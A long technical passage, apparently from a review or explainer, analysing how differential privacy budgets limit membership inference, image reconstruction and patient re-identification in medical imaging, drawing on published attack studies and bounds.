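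Gaussian noise makes such extreme cases rare, and the tighter limit that Kulynych and colleagues prove for questions with two answers takes this into account. Let $p$ be the chance that the patient has the condition, and $\alpha$ the attacker's false positive rate. The attacker can go wrong by flagging a healthy patient, with probability $(1-p)\alpha$, or by missing a sick one, with probability at least $p f(\alpha)$, where $f$ is the trade-off curve under replace-one. So

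$$\text{accuracy} \le 1 - \min_{\alpha}\big[(1-p)\,\alpha + p\,f(\alpha)\big].$$

The general formula gives a looser bound because it limits the attacker's success on sick and healthy patients separately. It doesn't account for the fact that an attacker who guesses "sick" more often, to identify more of the sick patients, must also be wrong about more of the healthy ones.

At an epsilon of 8 and a delta of 1 in 100,000, accuracy for the 1% condition is at most 99.997% under the general formula and 99.01% under the tighter one. Suppose the best possible attack were run separately on each of 100,000 patients, 1,000 of whom have the condition. It would flag 27 patients with the condition and 16 without it. Accuracy would rise by only 0.01 percentage points, but 63% of the flagged patients would have the condition.

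The result is much worse for patients if the epsilon of 8 is based on the add-or-remove definition, as it usually is in papers on DP-SGD. The same attacker could flag 613 of the 1,000 patients with the condition and only 115 of the others. These figures assume that changing a patient's label reverses the direction of the gradient, as it does in a classifier with a single yes-or-no output and the usual loss function. The attacker still needs to know every other record, so a stranger with only the finished classifier would probably be far less accurate.

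#### What the attacker already knows

The 1% figure applies to the "marketer", who knows only how common the condition is. A "journalist" who finds out that the patient is 85 and a heavy smoker might start at 20%. The table gives the highest possible accuracy for different starting probabilities, with Gaussian noise and the same delta.

| Chance she has it, before the release | Best guess alone | Epsilon 1, replace-one | Epsilon 8, replace-one | Epsilon 1, add-or-remove | Epsilon 8, add-or-remove |
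|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 99.00% | 99.01% | 99.00% | 99.50% |
| 20% | 80% | 80% | 86% | 80% | 96% |
| 50% | 50% | 55% | 80% | 61% | 95% |

Knowing more about this patient lowers the baseline from 99% to 80%, because guessing "no" is now wrong more often. It also leaves more room for the model to improve the attacker's guess. At an epsilon of 8 under replace-one, the attacker's accuracy can rise by 6 points if the starting probability of disease is 20%, but by only 0.01 points if it is 1%. A hospital that calculates the risk from prevalence alone could badly understate it for older patients, or for anyone in a dataset where the disease is common.

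### The published figure for a rare disease

Kulynych and colleagues also give a reassuring figure without stating its baseline. They consider an attacker who uses the state-level census data, with an epsilon of 10.6, to infer whether someone has a disease that affects 1 in 10,000 people. (The example is hypothetical, since the census doesn't ask about diseases.) They put the attacker's advantage at under 0.001 percentage points.

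Their baseline is to always guess the likeliest answer, here "no", which is right 99.99% of the time. Even an attacker who knew everyone's diagnosis could beat it by only 0.01 percentage points. Their general formula gives a limit of almost exactly 0.01 percentage points, ten times the published figure. A mix-up of units might explain the difference, since 0.01 percentage points is 0.0001 as a fraction, which is below 0.001. The tighter limit for yes-or-no questions is practically zero, which would fit the published figure if the guarantee is replace-one.

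A reader might instead take 1 in 10,000 as the baseline. The general formula would then put the maximum success rate at about 1%, and the advantage over the baseline would be roughly a thousand times the published one.

The figure of 0.001 points does not show how well the census noise protects one person. A more useful measure is how far an attacker's suspicion of that person could rise. By the definition of differential privacy alone, an epsilon of 10.6 could raise it from 0.01% to 80%. Gaussian noise with the same worst-case advantage as the census data, 52 points, gives a better idea of what to expect. If the person has the disease, the attacker's estimate would typically rise from 0.01% to about 0.03%, and it would stay below 1% in 99% of releases. The census noise would therefore protect this person well against an attacker who starts out knowing only the disease's prevalence.

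## What reconstruction attacks recover at each budget

Reconstruction is harder than membership inference because the attacker needs far more than the single bit that membership reveals. A small X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels in 256 shades of grey takes about 400,000 bits to store uncompressed. Compression can shrink that greatly because neighbouring pixels look alike, but thousands of bits remain.

Differential privacy limits how much information a trained network can reveal about any one record. With Gaussian noise, the limit is $\rho = \mu^2/2$ nats on average. Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli (2026) base their analysis on this limit in *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy*. At a delta of 1 in 100,000, it is about 2 bits for an epsilon of 8 and 0.05 bits for an epsilon of 1, so an attacker trying to reconstruct a whole X-ray must get nearly all of the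 information from other sources.

Networks trained without differential privacy have no guaranteed limit on what an attacker can reconstruct. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) considers an attacker who knows every training image except one. The attacker trains thousands of classifiers, each on the known images plus a different substitute for the missing one, then trains another network to reconstruct the substitute from a classifier's parameters. Given the real classifier's parameters, this network produced close copies of missing handwritten digits and small colour photographs. The attack worked almost as well using only the classifier's outputs.

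The attack failed if the attacker didn't know the random parameters from which training had started, even with 5 million shadow models. That is somewhat reassuring for a hospital that trains from scratch, but one that adapts a public pretrained network reveals most of its starting parameters. Differential privacy also stopped the attack. On the digits, a large epsilon was enough and barely reduced accuracy. At stricter budgets the attack still produced realistic digits, but they didn't match the originals.

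### Reconstruction robustness

Balle and colleagues turned this into a definition. Choose a measure of error $\ell$ between the recovered image and the real one, and a threshold $\eta$ below which the copy counts as a success. Let $Z$ be the patient's scan, which the attacker knows only as a set of possibilities with a probability for each, and let $D_-$ be all the other scans. Training procedure $M$ is $(\eta, \gamma)$-reconstruction robust if, for every $D_-$ and every attack $R$,

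$$\Pr\big[\ell\big(Z,\, R(M(D_- \cup \{Z\}))\big) \le \eta\big] \le \gamma .$$

In words, no attack produces a close enough copy with a probability above $\gamma$. As *ATTAXONOMY* (2024) points out, $\gamma$ depends heavily on the data and on the measure of error, so it has to be compared with the baseline, written $\kappa$ here. Ignoring delta, Balle and colleagues prove that

$$\gamma \le \kappa\, e^{\varepsilon}.$$

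If an attacker's best guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, an epsilon of 8 raises that chance to at most 0.3%. The trade-off curve for Gaussian noise gives a tighter limit of 0.1%. Kulynych and colleagues later extended the formula for this limit to other attacks.

Balle and colleagues describe how closely a reconstruction must match the original to count as a breach as a policy question. In their example, a reconstructed photograph of a car is a breach if the licence plate is readable, even if the background is wrong. For a head MRI, the equivalent might be a recognisable face.

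*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) compared attackers with different levels of access. Attacks on the finished classifier failed at every reasonable epsilon. An attacker who saw the noisy gradient from every training step did much better, but only at budgets far above 8. Reconstructions of digits became good at an epsilon between 100 and 1,000, and those of colour photographs between 1,000 and 10,000.

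The attacker then received a list of ten images, one of which was the target. The attacker computed the gradient that each candidate would have produced and picked the one that best matched the noisy gradients, without having to reconstruct an image. At an epsilon of 4, with every image in every batch, the attack picked the right image about 32% of the time. The theoretical limit was about 35%, and a blind guess would be right 10% of the time. So the limits are close to what an attack can achieve if the attacker already has the target image on a list.

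### Three medical datasets and three attackers

The most direct evidence on scans comes from Ziller, Mueller and colleagues, in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, the 2024 journal version of their 2023 paper. They trained networks on three datasets at budgets from 1 to a trillion:

- RadImageNet has radiology images for the network to classify.
- HAM10000 has 10,015 photographs of skin lesions. The network had to pick out the 1,954 that needed immediate treatment.
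- MSD Liver is a small set of CT scans on which the network had to outline the liver and any tumours.

The researchers estimated the risk from three attackers at each budget. The worst-case attacker has the dataset and only needs to match the evidence from training to the right image. The "relaxed" attacker doesn't have the image in advance. The calculation for this attacker assumes that the reconstruction method either works perfectly or fails. It then puts an upper limit on how often the attacker can correctly tell that a result is genuine. The risk estimates for both of these attackers are upper bounds.

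For the "realistic" attacker they ran an actual attack. Several hospitals train a network together, and the central server is malicious. It can't see any scans, but it chooses the network's design and settings, and the hospitals obediently send back gradients. The server puts an extra layer at the front of the network, in which each unit computes $y_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i$ from the image $x$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ for the weights is the image multiplied by a single number, and the gradient for $b_i$ is that same number. Dividing one by the other gives the image:

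$$x = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial w_i}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial b_i}.$$

The server also sets the batch size to one, so no two images overlap. A recovered image counted as a success if it scored above 80% against the original on structural similarity, a standard measure of how alike two images look.

The table gives accuracy and risk at a delta of 8 in 10 million. The accuracy score for RadImageNet and HAM10000 is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0% for guessing and 100% for a perfect classifier. For MSD Liver it is the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the network's outline and the correct one. The table lists the Dice score for the liver first, then the one for tumours.

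| Dataset | Epsilon | Score | Worst-case bound | Relaxed bound | Tested attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet | 1 | 65.0% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0% |
| | 8 | 68.8% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0% |
| | 32 | 70.0% | 13.18% | 3.96% | 0% |
| | 1 trillion | 70.8% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| | No privacy | 71.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| HAM10000 | 1 | 15.6% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0% |
| | 8 | 37.5% | 1.22% | 0.04% | 0% |
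| | 20 | 42.8% | 22.30% | 0.78% | 0% |
| | 1 billion | 52.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| | No privacy | 51.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MSD Liver | 1 | 42.8% / 1.0% | 1.66% | 0.97% | 0% |
| | 8 | 74.7% / 3.0% | 17.96% | 3.68% | 0% |
| | 20 | 79.1% / 5.6% | 74.24% | 27.37% | 0% |
| | 1 billion | 91.2% / 29.7% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| | No privacy | 91.6% / 28.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

(For RadImageNet at an epsilon of 32, the paper's text gives the worst-case risk as 15%, while its table has 13.18%.)

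At an epsilon of 8, the RadImageNet classifier kept 96% of its non-private score, the skin classifier kept 73%, and the liver network could hardly find tumours. The researchers trained every network from scratch, without pretraining on public photographs, which probably made the drops in performance larger than necessary.

At a privacy budget of a billion, the scores for the two small datasets were statistically indistinguishable from the scores without differential privacy. Each setting had five training runs, so the test could have missed a difference of a point or two.

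Ziller and colleagues conclude that very large budgets can stop realistic reconstruction with almost no loss of accuracy, and that using sensitive data without differential privacy is negligent. They reserve smaller budgets for cases where membership in the dataset itself needs protection.

### Why an epsilon of 8 gives 0.04% in one dataset and 18% in another

The worst-case bounds differ between datasets mostly because the attacker has to choose from different numbers of images. At epsilons of 1 and 8, the Gaussian formula comes close to the published bounds if the attacker has a little over 100 candidates for MSD Liver, about 10,000 for HAM10000 and more than a million for RadImageNet. A blind guess would then be right nearly 1% of the time on MSD Liver, but less than one time in a million on RadImageNet. An epsilon of 8 can raise the RadImageNet chance several hundredfold, but only to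 0.04%.

The figure for RadImageNet is low mostly because the attacker has to choose among a million candidates. If an attacker could narrow these to 100, the limit would rise to roughly 20%, about the same as for MSD Liver.

The risk of reconstruction at a given epsilon also depends on training settings. Hayes and colleagues kept epsilon at 4 and the number of steps at 100 while varying the sampling rate and adjusting the noise to match. When the attacker had ten candidate images to choose from, the upper limit on its success rate was about 20% if each image had a 1% chance of entering a batch, and about 35% if it had a 99% chance. Their own attack succeeded 15% and 32% of the time. They conclude that epsilon alone isn't enough to judge how well a model resists reconstruction.

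Training on a small dataset usually uses each scan more often, so each step needs more noise to stay within the same budget. At an epsilon of 8, the noise multiplier in Ziller and colleagues' attack was 0.34 for RadImageNet and 1.66 for the smaller MSD Liver dataset. A server that examines gradients one at a time has to overcome the noise in a single step, so the liver scans would be the hardest to recover, even though they have by far the highest worst-case bound.

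A hospital can calculate the bound for its own settings instead of using one from another dataset. The study's code, which a1302z published as *Reconciling Privacy And Accuracy in Medical Imaging*, includes a script for this.

### What one failed attack can prove

The last column of the table has a zero at every budget, including those where the two columns beside it say 100%. These figures don't conflict. The bounds at a billion and a trillion are so weak that they rule nothing out, and the zero records what happened when one team tried one method. Ziller and colleagues acknowledge that without a theoretical limit for this attacker, future attacks could come closer to the upper bound. They warn readers against using the results as a licence for arbitrarily high budgets. (The printed sentence has lost its "not", but the meaning is clear from what follows.)

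The attack failed because the noise was much larger than the clipped signal. Suppose the whole gradient is a copy of a grey image of 224 by 224 pixels. Clipping shrinks the gradient to length $C$ at most, so a typical pixel has a value of about $C/224$. At an epsilon of a trillion on RadImageNet, the noise multiplier was 0.054, so every pixel received noise of about $0.054C$, or 12 times its value. The division then returns an image that is mostly noise.

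An attacker whose list of candidate images includes the right one faces the same noise but can add up the evidence from all 50,000 pixels. The total signal is about 18 times the noise, so the attacker can easily identify the image. The gradient still contains the information, and the server failed because it treated each pixel separately.

An attacker could do better even without a list. The researchers scored each recovered image by the best result from any single gradient, but a server that could tell which gradients came from the same scan could average them. Averaging 100 noisy copies would cut the noise tenfold. The 80% threshold may also miss harm, since a blurred image could fall well short of it and still show a missing breast. The attack did start to work once the noise was small enough. At an epsilon of $10^{15}$, it recovered 39% of MSD Liver images with a similarity error of at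 most 10%.

In other ways, the test exaggerates the danger. Any hospital that checked the network it received would notice the extra layer. The attack was also much weaker when the attacker could not control the batch size. With RadImageNet's real batches of 3,328 images, it recovered fewer than 5% of images even without differential privacy.

The stated budgets have two gaps that are common in imaging papers. First, they apply to each image. RadImageNet includes several images of some patients but doesn't record which images belong to whom, so nobody can calculate the guarantee for each patient. Second, the researchers tuned their settings on the same data, and the epsilon of a single training run doesn't include the privacy loss from tuning.

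### Attackers who know what images look like

Ziller and colleagues' server had no prior knowledge of scans. *From Mean to Extreme* (2024), which set out formal limits for attackers without such knowledge, warned that real attackers know a good deal. It also suggested that diffusion models could make attacks substantially more successful. These are networks that have learned to turn noise into realistic images by removing the noise a little at a time.

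Schwethelm, Kaiser and colleagues, including Ziller and Kaissis, built that attack in *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models* (2024). As before, a malicious server designs the network so that the gradient is a copy of the image, and DP-SGD clips it and adds noise. The attacker then feeds the noisy copy into a diffusion model at the step where images have the same amount of noise, and runs the remaining denoising steps.

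The paper tested 5,000 images from each of three public collections: small photographs of objects and animals, celebrity faces, and larger photographs of many kinds. It reports $\mu$, the ratio of signal to noise in the gradient, instead of epsilon. With a clipping bound of 1, $\mu$ is one divided by the noise multiplier.

| $\mu$ | What the diffusion model produced |
|---|---|
| 5 or less | Realistic images with no more likeness to the original than any other image in the collection |
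| Around 20 | Different images that shared features with the original, such as the type of object, the colours or a person's gender |
| Well above 20 | Images increasingly close to the original |

The attacker can't compare the results with the original, and a diffusion model will always produce something plausible. Schwethelm and colleagues therefore ran the model five times on the same noisy image and looked for features that stayed the same, since those probably came from the original. For one celebrity, hair colour stayed the same down to a $\mu$ of 20 and gender down to 5.

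For a single release at a delta of 1 in 100,000, a $\mu$ of 1.67 corresponds to an epsilon of 8, a $\mu$ of 5 to about 33, and a $\mu$ of 20 to about 280. But training involves many releases, and this attack works on one gradient at a time, so the noise in each step is a better guide. The next table converts the noise multipliers from Ziller and colleagues' attack into $\mu$ per gradient.

| Dataset | Epsilon 8 | Epsilon 20 or 32 | Largest budget tested |
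|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet | 2.9 | 3.7 | 19 |
| HAM10000 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 50 |
| MSD Liver | 0.6 | 1.0 | 185 |

Up to an epsilon of 32, all three datasets stay below 5, a range in which the diffusion model recovered nothing specific. At an epsilon of a billion or a trillion, all three are at or above the level where it recovered features of the original, with the skin photographs and liver scans far above. The comparison is rough because the two attacks used different network designs and the images differ in size and kind. Even so, it seriously weakens the claim that very large budgets are enough. The zeros at those budgets are probably due largely to the attacker not knowing what scans look like. *Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models for Private Image Reconstruction* (Huang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) uses diffusion models in a similar way. Its attack starts from random noise and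 uses the leaked gradient to steer the model towards the private image, even when the gradient includes a small amount of differentially private noise.

In their paper's only test on scans, Schwethelm and colleagues used a diffusion model trained on ordinary photographs to try to recover chest X-rays from CheXpert. It did worse than on photographs, especially at high noise, but still gave reasonable results when privacy was weak. An attacker could instead download CheXpert and train a diffusion model on X-rays, so this result probably understates the risk.

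Nobody seems to have published a test of whether reconstructed medical images can be matched to the originals at a range of stated epsilons. *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning* (2025) examines such matching for medical images used in joint training. It reports that clipping gradients, or sending only some of their entries, protected less well against attacks that gradually adjust an image to fit the gradient than against model-based attacks. Clipping without noise provides no differential privacy, so this result isn't evidence against DP-SGD.

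A list of candidates helps an attacker far more than a good diffusion model does. At a $\mu$ of 5, the diffusion model recovers nothing specific, but under the Gaussian formula an attacker with 256 candidates could pick the right one at most 99% of the time. At an epsilon of 8, the limit is 16%.

### Limits that hold whatever the attacker knows about images

Attacks will improve, so a lower bound on the error of every possible reconstruction is more reassuring than another failed attack. Bourne and Allison calculated one in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (October 2026). They assume an attacker who sees every training step, has every other training image and knows exactly how images of that kind vary, so even a perfect diffusion model can't get the error below the bound.

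The calculation combines two quantities. One is the most information that training can reveal about an image, which depends only on the sampling rate, noise and number of steps. The other is how unpredictable such images are to begin with, which the researchers estimated from samples. The result is the smallest average error an attack can achieve, as a share of the error from the best guess made without the model. A share of 100% means the model did not help the attacker.

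At an epsilon of 8, the attacker's error was at least 68% to 75% of the error from guessing, on four public sets of digits, objects, faces and photographs. For faces at an epsilon of 16, the minimum was 51%, or 59% with a measure closer to human perception. The network at that epsilon was only one point less accurate than without privacy. The true protection is probably better, because the proof assumes that an attacker could use all the leaked information against every part of the image at once.

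These are averages over a whole population, so an attack may recover some images much better than the limit suggests. That matters for patients with unusual scans, as it did with membership inference. The experiments included no medical images. Scans of one body part resemble each other more than photographs do, so both the guess and the limit could differ for them.

Cairney-Leeming and colleagues studied how large a budget can get before reconstruction becomes possible. For an image with $d$ independent values that follow bell curves, their limit simplifies to

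$$\frac{\text{average squared error}}{\text{squared error of a blind guess}} \ge e^{-2\rho/d}.$$

The attacker learns almost nothing about the image as a whole when $\rho$ is much smaller than $d$, but this limit on what the attacker can learn disappears when $\rho$ is much larger. The paper also describes an attack on linear regression, a much simpler model than a neural network, that succeeds once $\rho$ is well above $d$. On photographs of elephants and pandas at several resolutions, the change came at about the predicted point each time.

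This explains why large budgets can defeat reconstruction. A colour photograph of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, while $\rho$ at an epsilon of 8 is about 1.4. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues use a looser conversion, which gives 1.05. The same reasoning does not support a budget of a billion, where $\rho$ can also be about a billion, far more than the number of pixels in an X-ray.

The relevant number is usually smaller than the pixel count. If the images vary in only $s$ independent ways and the attacker knows those ways, the change comes when $\rho$ is about $s$. Chest X-rays all show ribs, lungs and a heart in much the same places, so $s$ could be far below the number of pixels. Nobody appears to have measured $s$ for this purpose.

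The same formula applies to part of an image. At an epsilon of 8, an attacker trying to recover all 12,288 values of the photograph will have at least 99.98% of the squared error of a blind guess. That minimum falls to 76% for ten independent values and to 6% for a single value, such as the size of the heart. The 2 bits that the network may reveal are far too few to reconstruct an X-ray, but in the worst case they could all concern the one feature that the patient most wants to hide. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) extends such guarantees to more realistic attackers, and its limits also depend on how likely a guess was to succeed beforehand. A hospital that relies on the difficulty of reconstruction therefore has to name the features it wants to protect and estimate realistically how well an attacker could already guess each one.

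## When images are shared instead of a model

A classifier's epsilon doesn't cover scans that the hospital also publishes. The X-rays in CheXpert, for example, are online, so researchers who train on them at an epsilon of 8 are only testing how well a method would protect a hospital's private scans. The risk to the CheXpert patients depends on what people can work out from the images.

### Faces in head scans

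A head MRI records the skin as well as the brain, so software can turn it into a 3D model of the patient's face. Schwarz, Kremers and colleagues (2019), in *Identification of Anonymous MRI Research Participants with Face-Recognition Software*, photographed 84 volunteers and made ten photograph-like pictures from each person's MRI. Microsoft's face recognition software then compared the photographs with the pictures. It chose the right scan for 70 of the 84 people (83%) and ranked it in the top five for 80. *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data* (Jwa, Koyejo and Poldrack, 2024) reports that newer software was right 97% of the time in a 2021 follow-up on 157 people.

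Microsoft has since restricted access to its software. *Measuring the Potential Risk of Re-identification of Imaging Research Participants* (Prakaashana, Savvides and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested free packages on 182 people. The best were right 58% to 59% of the time, compared with about 0.5% for a blind guess.

These tests were fairly easy for the attacker because the pool was small and contained a scan of everyone photographed. Looking for a known person among a dataset's scans is also easier than searching the world's population for the owner of an unnamed scan, as the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* points out.

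The usual remedy is defacing, which removes or blurs the face before release. In the 2021 follow-up, two common defacing programs left part of the face in 11% and 13% of scans, and the software still matched 10% of people. Filling in the missing region with an average face raised the match rates to 33% and 38%.

Jwa and colleagues simulated a larger pool by creating artificial people with 1,000 random features each. They set the noise so that the match rate among 157 people was about 10% or 38%, then enlarged the pool to as many as 865,000, roughly the number of people aged 20 to 49 in the Pittsburgh area.

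| People in the pool | Match rate, defaced | Match rate, defaced and filled in |
|---|---|---|
| 157 | 9.6% | 37.6% |
| 6,500 | 0.8% | 8.6% |
| 70,000 | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| 865,000 | 0.03% | 0.6% |

Datasets often publish a patient's sex, race and age alongside the scans. An attacker who knows these, with age to within five years, can narrow the pool to 6,500. The 0.8% match rate is low, but about 50 times that of a random guess.

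The simulation probably understates the risk for some patients, because it made everyone equally hard to recognise. In the real experiment, most successful matches seem to have come from scans where defacing had left part of a face. A patient with such a scan may be nearly as easy to recognise as one with an intact scan. A hospital can check for incomplete defacing by rendering every defaced scan before release.

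Thorough defacing can stop software from matching most patients' faces across scans. *Development of a defacing algorithm* (2025) used software to compare faces rendered from pairs of CT scans, each pair from the same head and neck cancer patient. The software matched 68 of 70 pairs before defacing and 3 of 70 afterwards, which was below its rate of false matches between different patients.

Covering only the eyes in a clinical photograph protects a patient's identity much less than covering the eyebrows, nose and mouth as well. *How much of a face is a face* (Cho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a diffusion model to fill in the covered parts of artificial faces. Face recognition matched 99% of the results to the originals when only the eyes had been covered, and 34% when the other features had been covered too. An attacker would normally have a different photograph of the patient, so the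 rates in a real attack would probably be lower.

### Bones, brains and retinas

The ribs and lungs in a chest X-ray are distinctive enough to link it to other X-rays of the same patient. Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature*, trained networks on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. Given one X-ray, a network ranked the others by how likely they were to show the same person. For patients not included in training, the top-ranked X-ray showed the same person 99.6% of the time. The same network's top-ranked X-ray was correct 94% of the time on CheXpert and 88% on a mixed collection of COVID-19 X-rays.

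Another network predicted whether two X-rays showed the same person. It recognised 86% of pairs taken twelve years apart, and new diseases made almost no difference.

Each search stayed within one dataset, so the study did not show that a patient in ChestX-ray14 could be found in CheXpert. X-rays from the same hospital may share traces of its equipment and processing, which the researchers suspect helped with matching. The ranking test was also easier than a real search because almost every X-ray had another from the same patient in the dataset. A ranking always puts some X-ray first, even if the person is not in the dataset, so an attacker still has to decide whether the top result is a real match. The best network for judging pairs wrongly matched 1.8% of pairs from different patients. At that rate, comparing one X-ray with all of ChestX-ray14 would produce about 2,000 false matches.

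Brain scans provide better evidence that images can be matched across datasets. In *Cross-Dataset Linkage of Brain MRI using Image Similarity Measures*, Sharma, Pölönen and colleagues (2026) removed everything but the brain from each scan, aligned the brains and used standard image similarity measures to compare them, without training a network. Matching was nearly perfect, including for 227 people scanned in two phases of an Alzheimer's study that used different scanning protocols. Most of the paired scans were one to three years apart, and some of the people had dementia.

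Sharing embeddings instead of scans doesn't solve the problem either. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* tested five networks. With the most revealing one, which had not been trained to recognise people, the embedding closest to that of a given scan came from the same person 99% of the time in a dataset of 69 people, and more than 90% of the time in a dataset of 150.

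Some of these networks are foundation models, meaning large networks trained on broad collections of data for many uses. Nebbia, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Re-identification of patients from imaging features extracted by foundation models*, studied the same risk in other kinds of image, and Seibel, Brügge and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Eye-dentity*, found that foundation models allow re-identification from retinal scans. In March 2026 a group led by Rui Santos responded to such findings in *npj Digital Medicine*. Their article is a commentary, as AuntMinnie's *Researchers optimistic on healthcare AI privacy risk fixes* makes clear, and its most striking figure, a re-identification rate of up to 94% for retinal images, comes from an earlier study. The commentary warns against confusing the prediction of age or sex with identifying a person, according to The Week's *Can AI identify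 you from medical images?*

#### Matching a scan is not the same as naming a patient

In all these anatomical tests, the attacker learns that two scans show the same person. To name that person, the attacker needs a scan already linked to a name, perhaps from a stolen CD or a breach at an insurer.

A panel of neuroimaging experts considers this obstacle large. In *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data*, Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues (2026) rated 34 kinds of brain data and classed only one, raw structural MRI and CT scans, as identifiable, because these scans include the face. They classed 20 others as distinctive, meaning that someone could tell individuals apart but would struggle to name them. Their main reason is that few public databases of brain scans have names attached. They also object to researchers calling mere matching "re-identification", since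 data protection officers may take the word literally.

The objection is fair, but hospitals should be careful about relying on the ratings. The panel considered only brains and skulls without visible abnormalities, and many patients are scanned because something is wrong. It also left out the age, sex and clinical details that usually accompany a scan. Matching two scans can also harm a patient when neither has her name attached. If one dataset includes her age and home region and another includes her diagnoses, the match links these details, which together may be enough to identify her.

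### Noise on each image

A hospital can give published scans a privacy budget (epsilon) by adding noise to every image before release, a form of local differential privacy. Packhäuser and colleagues mention this as a possible remedy but did not test it. Based on the arithmetic, it appears unworkable for budgets of 1 to 8.

The guarantee must make a patient's X-ray hard to tell from any other image that could have been in its place. Let each pixel run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). An all-black and an all-white image of 224 by 224 pixels are $\sqrt{224 \times 224} = 224$ apart, so Gaussian noise with parameter $\mu$ needs a standard deviation of

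$$\sigma = \frac{224}{\mu}$$

in every pixel. At a delta of 1 in 100,000, that is about 134 times the whole range from black to white for an epsilon of 8, and more than 800 times for an epsilon of 1. The result would look like static. Averaging 100,000 such X-rays would still leave noise of about 40% of the range in each pixel.

Reducing the resolution doesn't make the method work. Even if the hospital shrank the X-ray to a single pixel giving its average brightness, an epsilon of 8 would require noise of 0.6 times the brightness range.

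A published X-ray is useful only for what it shows about one patient, and the roughly 2 bits of information that an epsilon of 8 allows are too few to be useful to a radiologist. DP-SGD avoids this problem because training a classifier requires only what many patients' scans have in common.

There are cleverer methods than adding Gaussian noise. A hospital could take a public catalogue of 1,000 X-rays and publish the one closest to the patient's, sometimes substituting a random one. The published X-ray would be of someone else's chest, whatever the epsilon. At an epsilon of 8, the hospital could publish the closest match 75% of the time. At an epsilon of 1, it could do so only 0.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance.

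A recognisable scan with a supposedly small epsilon is therefore suspect. Noise of 10% of the pixel-value range leaves an X-ray grainy but readable, and gives the image an epsilon of about 2.5 million. A paper could report a much smaller number by treating one pixel as the privacy unit. For example, noise of 60% of the range gives each pixel an epsilon of 8, but the whole image an epsilon of around 70,000.

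Other methods alter each scan but provide no epsilon. *Semantics versus Identity* (2025) separates the features that identify a patient from those that matter medically, then uses a diffusion model to redraw the image from the medical features. The researchers test the result by attacking it with a re-identification network. If the attack fails, that is useful evidence of privacy, but a better network might still identify the patient.

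### What image generators memorise

A hospital can train a generator on real scans and publish the synthetic scans it produces, instead of altering the real ones. Synthetic scans aren't always anonymous, because generators sometimes reproduce the scans they were trained on.

Dar and colleagues (2025) found in *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data* that diffusion models trained without differential privacy had memorised about 37% of the patient data. They identified 69% of the synthetic images as copies of patients' scans. Larger datasets and smaller networks reduced the copying, while training for too long increased it.

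Membership inference also works on these generators. *Frequency-Calibrated Membership Inference Attacks on Medical Image Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Tokuoka and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that adds some noise to each image and has the diffusion model remove it. The model tends to restore images from its training set more faithfully. But plain images are easy to restore whether or not they were in the training set, and fine detail is always hard, so the attack compares only regions with medium detail.

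| Images | AUC | Members found at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 93% | 33% |
| Chest X-rays | 97% | 41% |

For comparison, Gaussian noise at an epsilon of 8 and a delta of 1 in 100,000 would limit any attack on single images to an AUC of 88% and a detection rate of 25%.

Both results may be higher than a typical hospital should expect. The MRI scans outside the training set all came from one hospital, and those inside it came from 16 others, so the attack may have worked partly by detecting differences between hospitals. The X-ray test did not have this problem, but the researchers trained that model for 300,000 steps of 64 images on only about 3,600 X-rays. That is more than 5,000 passes through the data, which makes memorisation more likely.

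The attacker also needs the diffusion model, so a hospital that publishes only synthetic images would block this attack. Some of those images could still be copies of the kind Dar and colleagues found.

### Synthetic scans with an epsilon

Training the generator with DP-SGD limits both kinds of leak. Because differential privacy is preserved under post-processing, the hospital can then publish as many synthetic scans as it likes without using more of the privacy budget.

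Kossen, Hirzel and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt at this with brain scans in *Toward Sharing Brain Images*. They used a generative adversarial network, in which a generator network makes images and a discriminator network learns to tell them from real ones. Only the discriminator sees patients' data, so only its gradients need clipping and noise. The generator produced small patches of blood vessel images with outlines of the vessels. The researchers then trained a segmentation network on these synthetic patches and tested it on scans from real patients.

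The Dice score, which measures overlap with the correct outline, was 0.84 without differential privacy and 0.75 at an epsilon of 7.4. Below an epsilon of 5, it fell under 0.61 and varied too much between runs to be usable. On patients from a second study, the score dropped from 0.88 to 0.69, about twice the drop from 0.84 to 0.75.

These scores make the method look more private than it was. The epsilon of 7.4 covers one patch, but each of the 41 patients in the training set contributed 1,000 patches. For all of a patient's patches, the group privacy rule gives an epsilon of 7,400 and a delta far above 1, which provides no privacy guarantee. Each batch of 32 patches contained, on average, nearly one from every patient. Covering whole patients at the same epsilon would have required far more noise, and the generator would probably have learned very little from only 41 patients.

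The study is now mainly useful as a warning about the privacy unit. Researchers have since moved from adversarial networks to diffusion models, which Daum and colleagues combined with differential privacy in 2024 to generate 3D medical images.

### Why a similarity check is not an epsilon

Many developers skip differential privacy and instead discard synthetic images that look too much like real ones. *Ensuring data protection for eye images* (Uschmann, Spreckelsen and Festag, 2026), for example, argues that training with DP-SGD gives either useful images or private ones, with little in between. Its alternative method fine-tunes a diffusion model on 2,000 photographs of eyes, then checks every synthetic image against those photographs.

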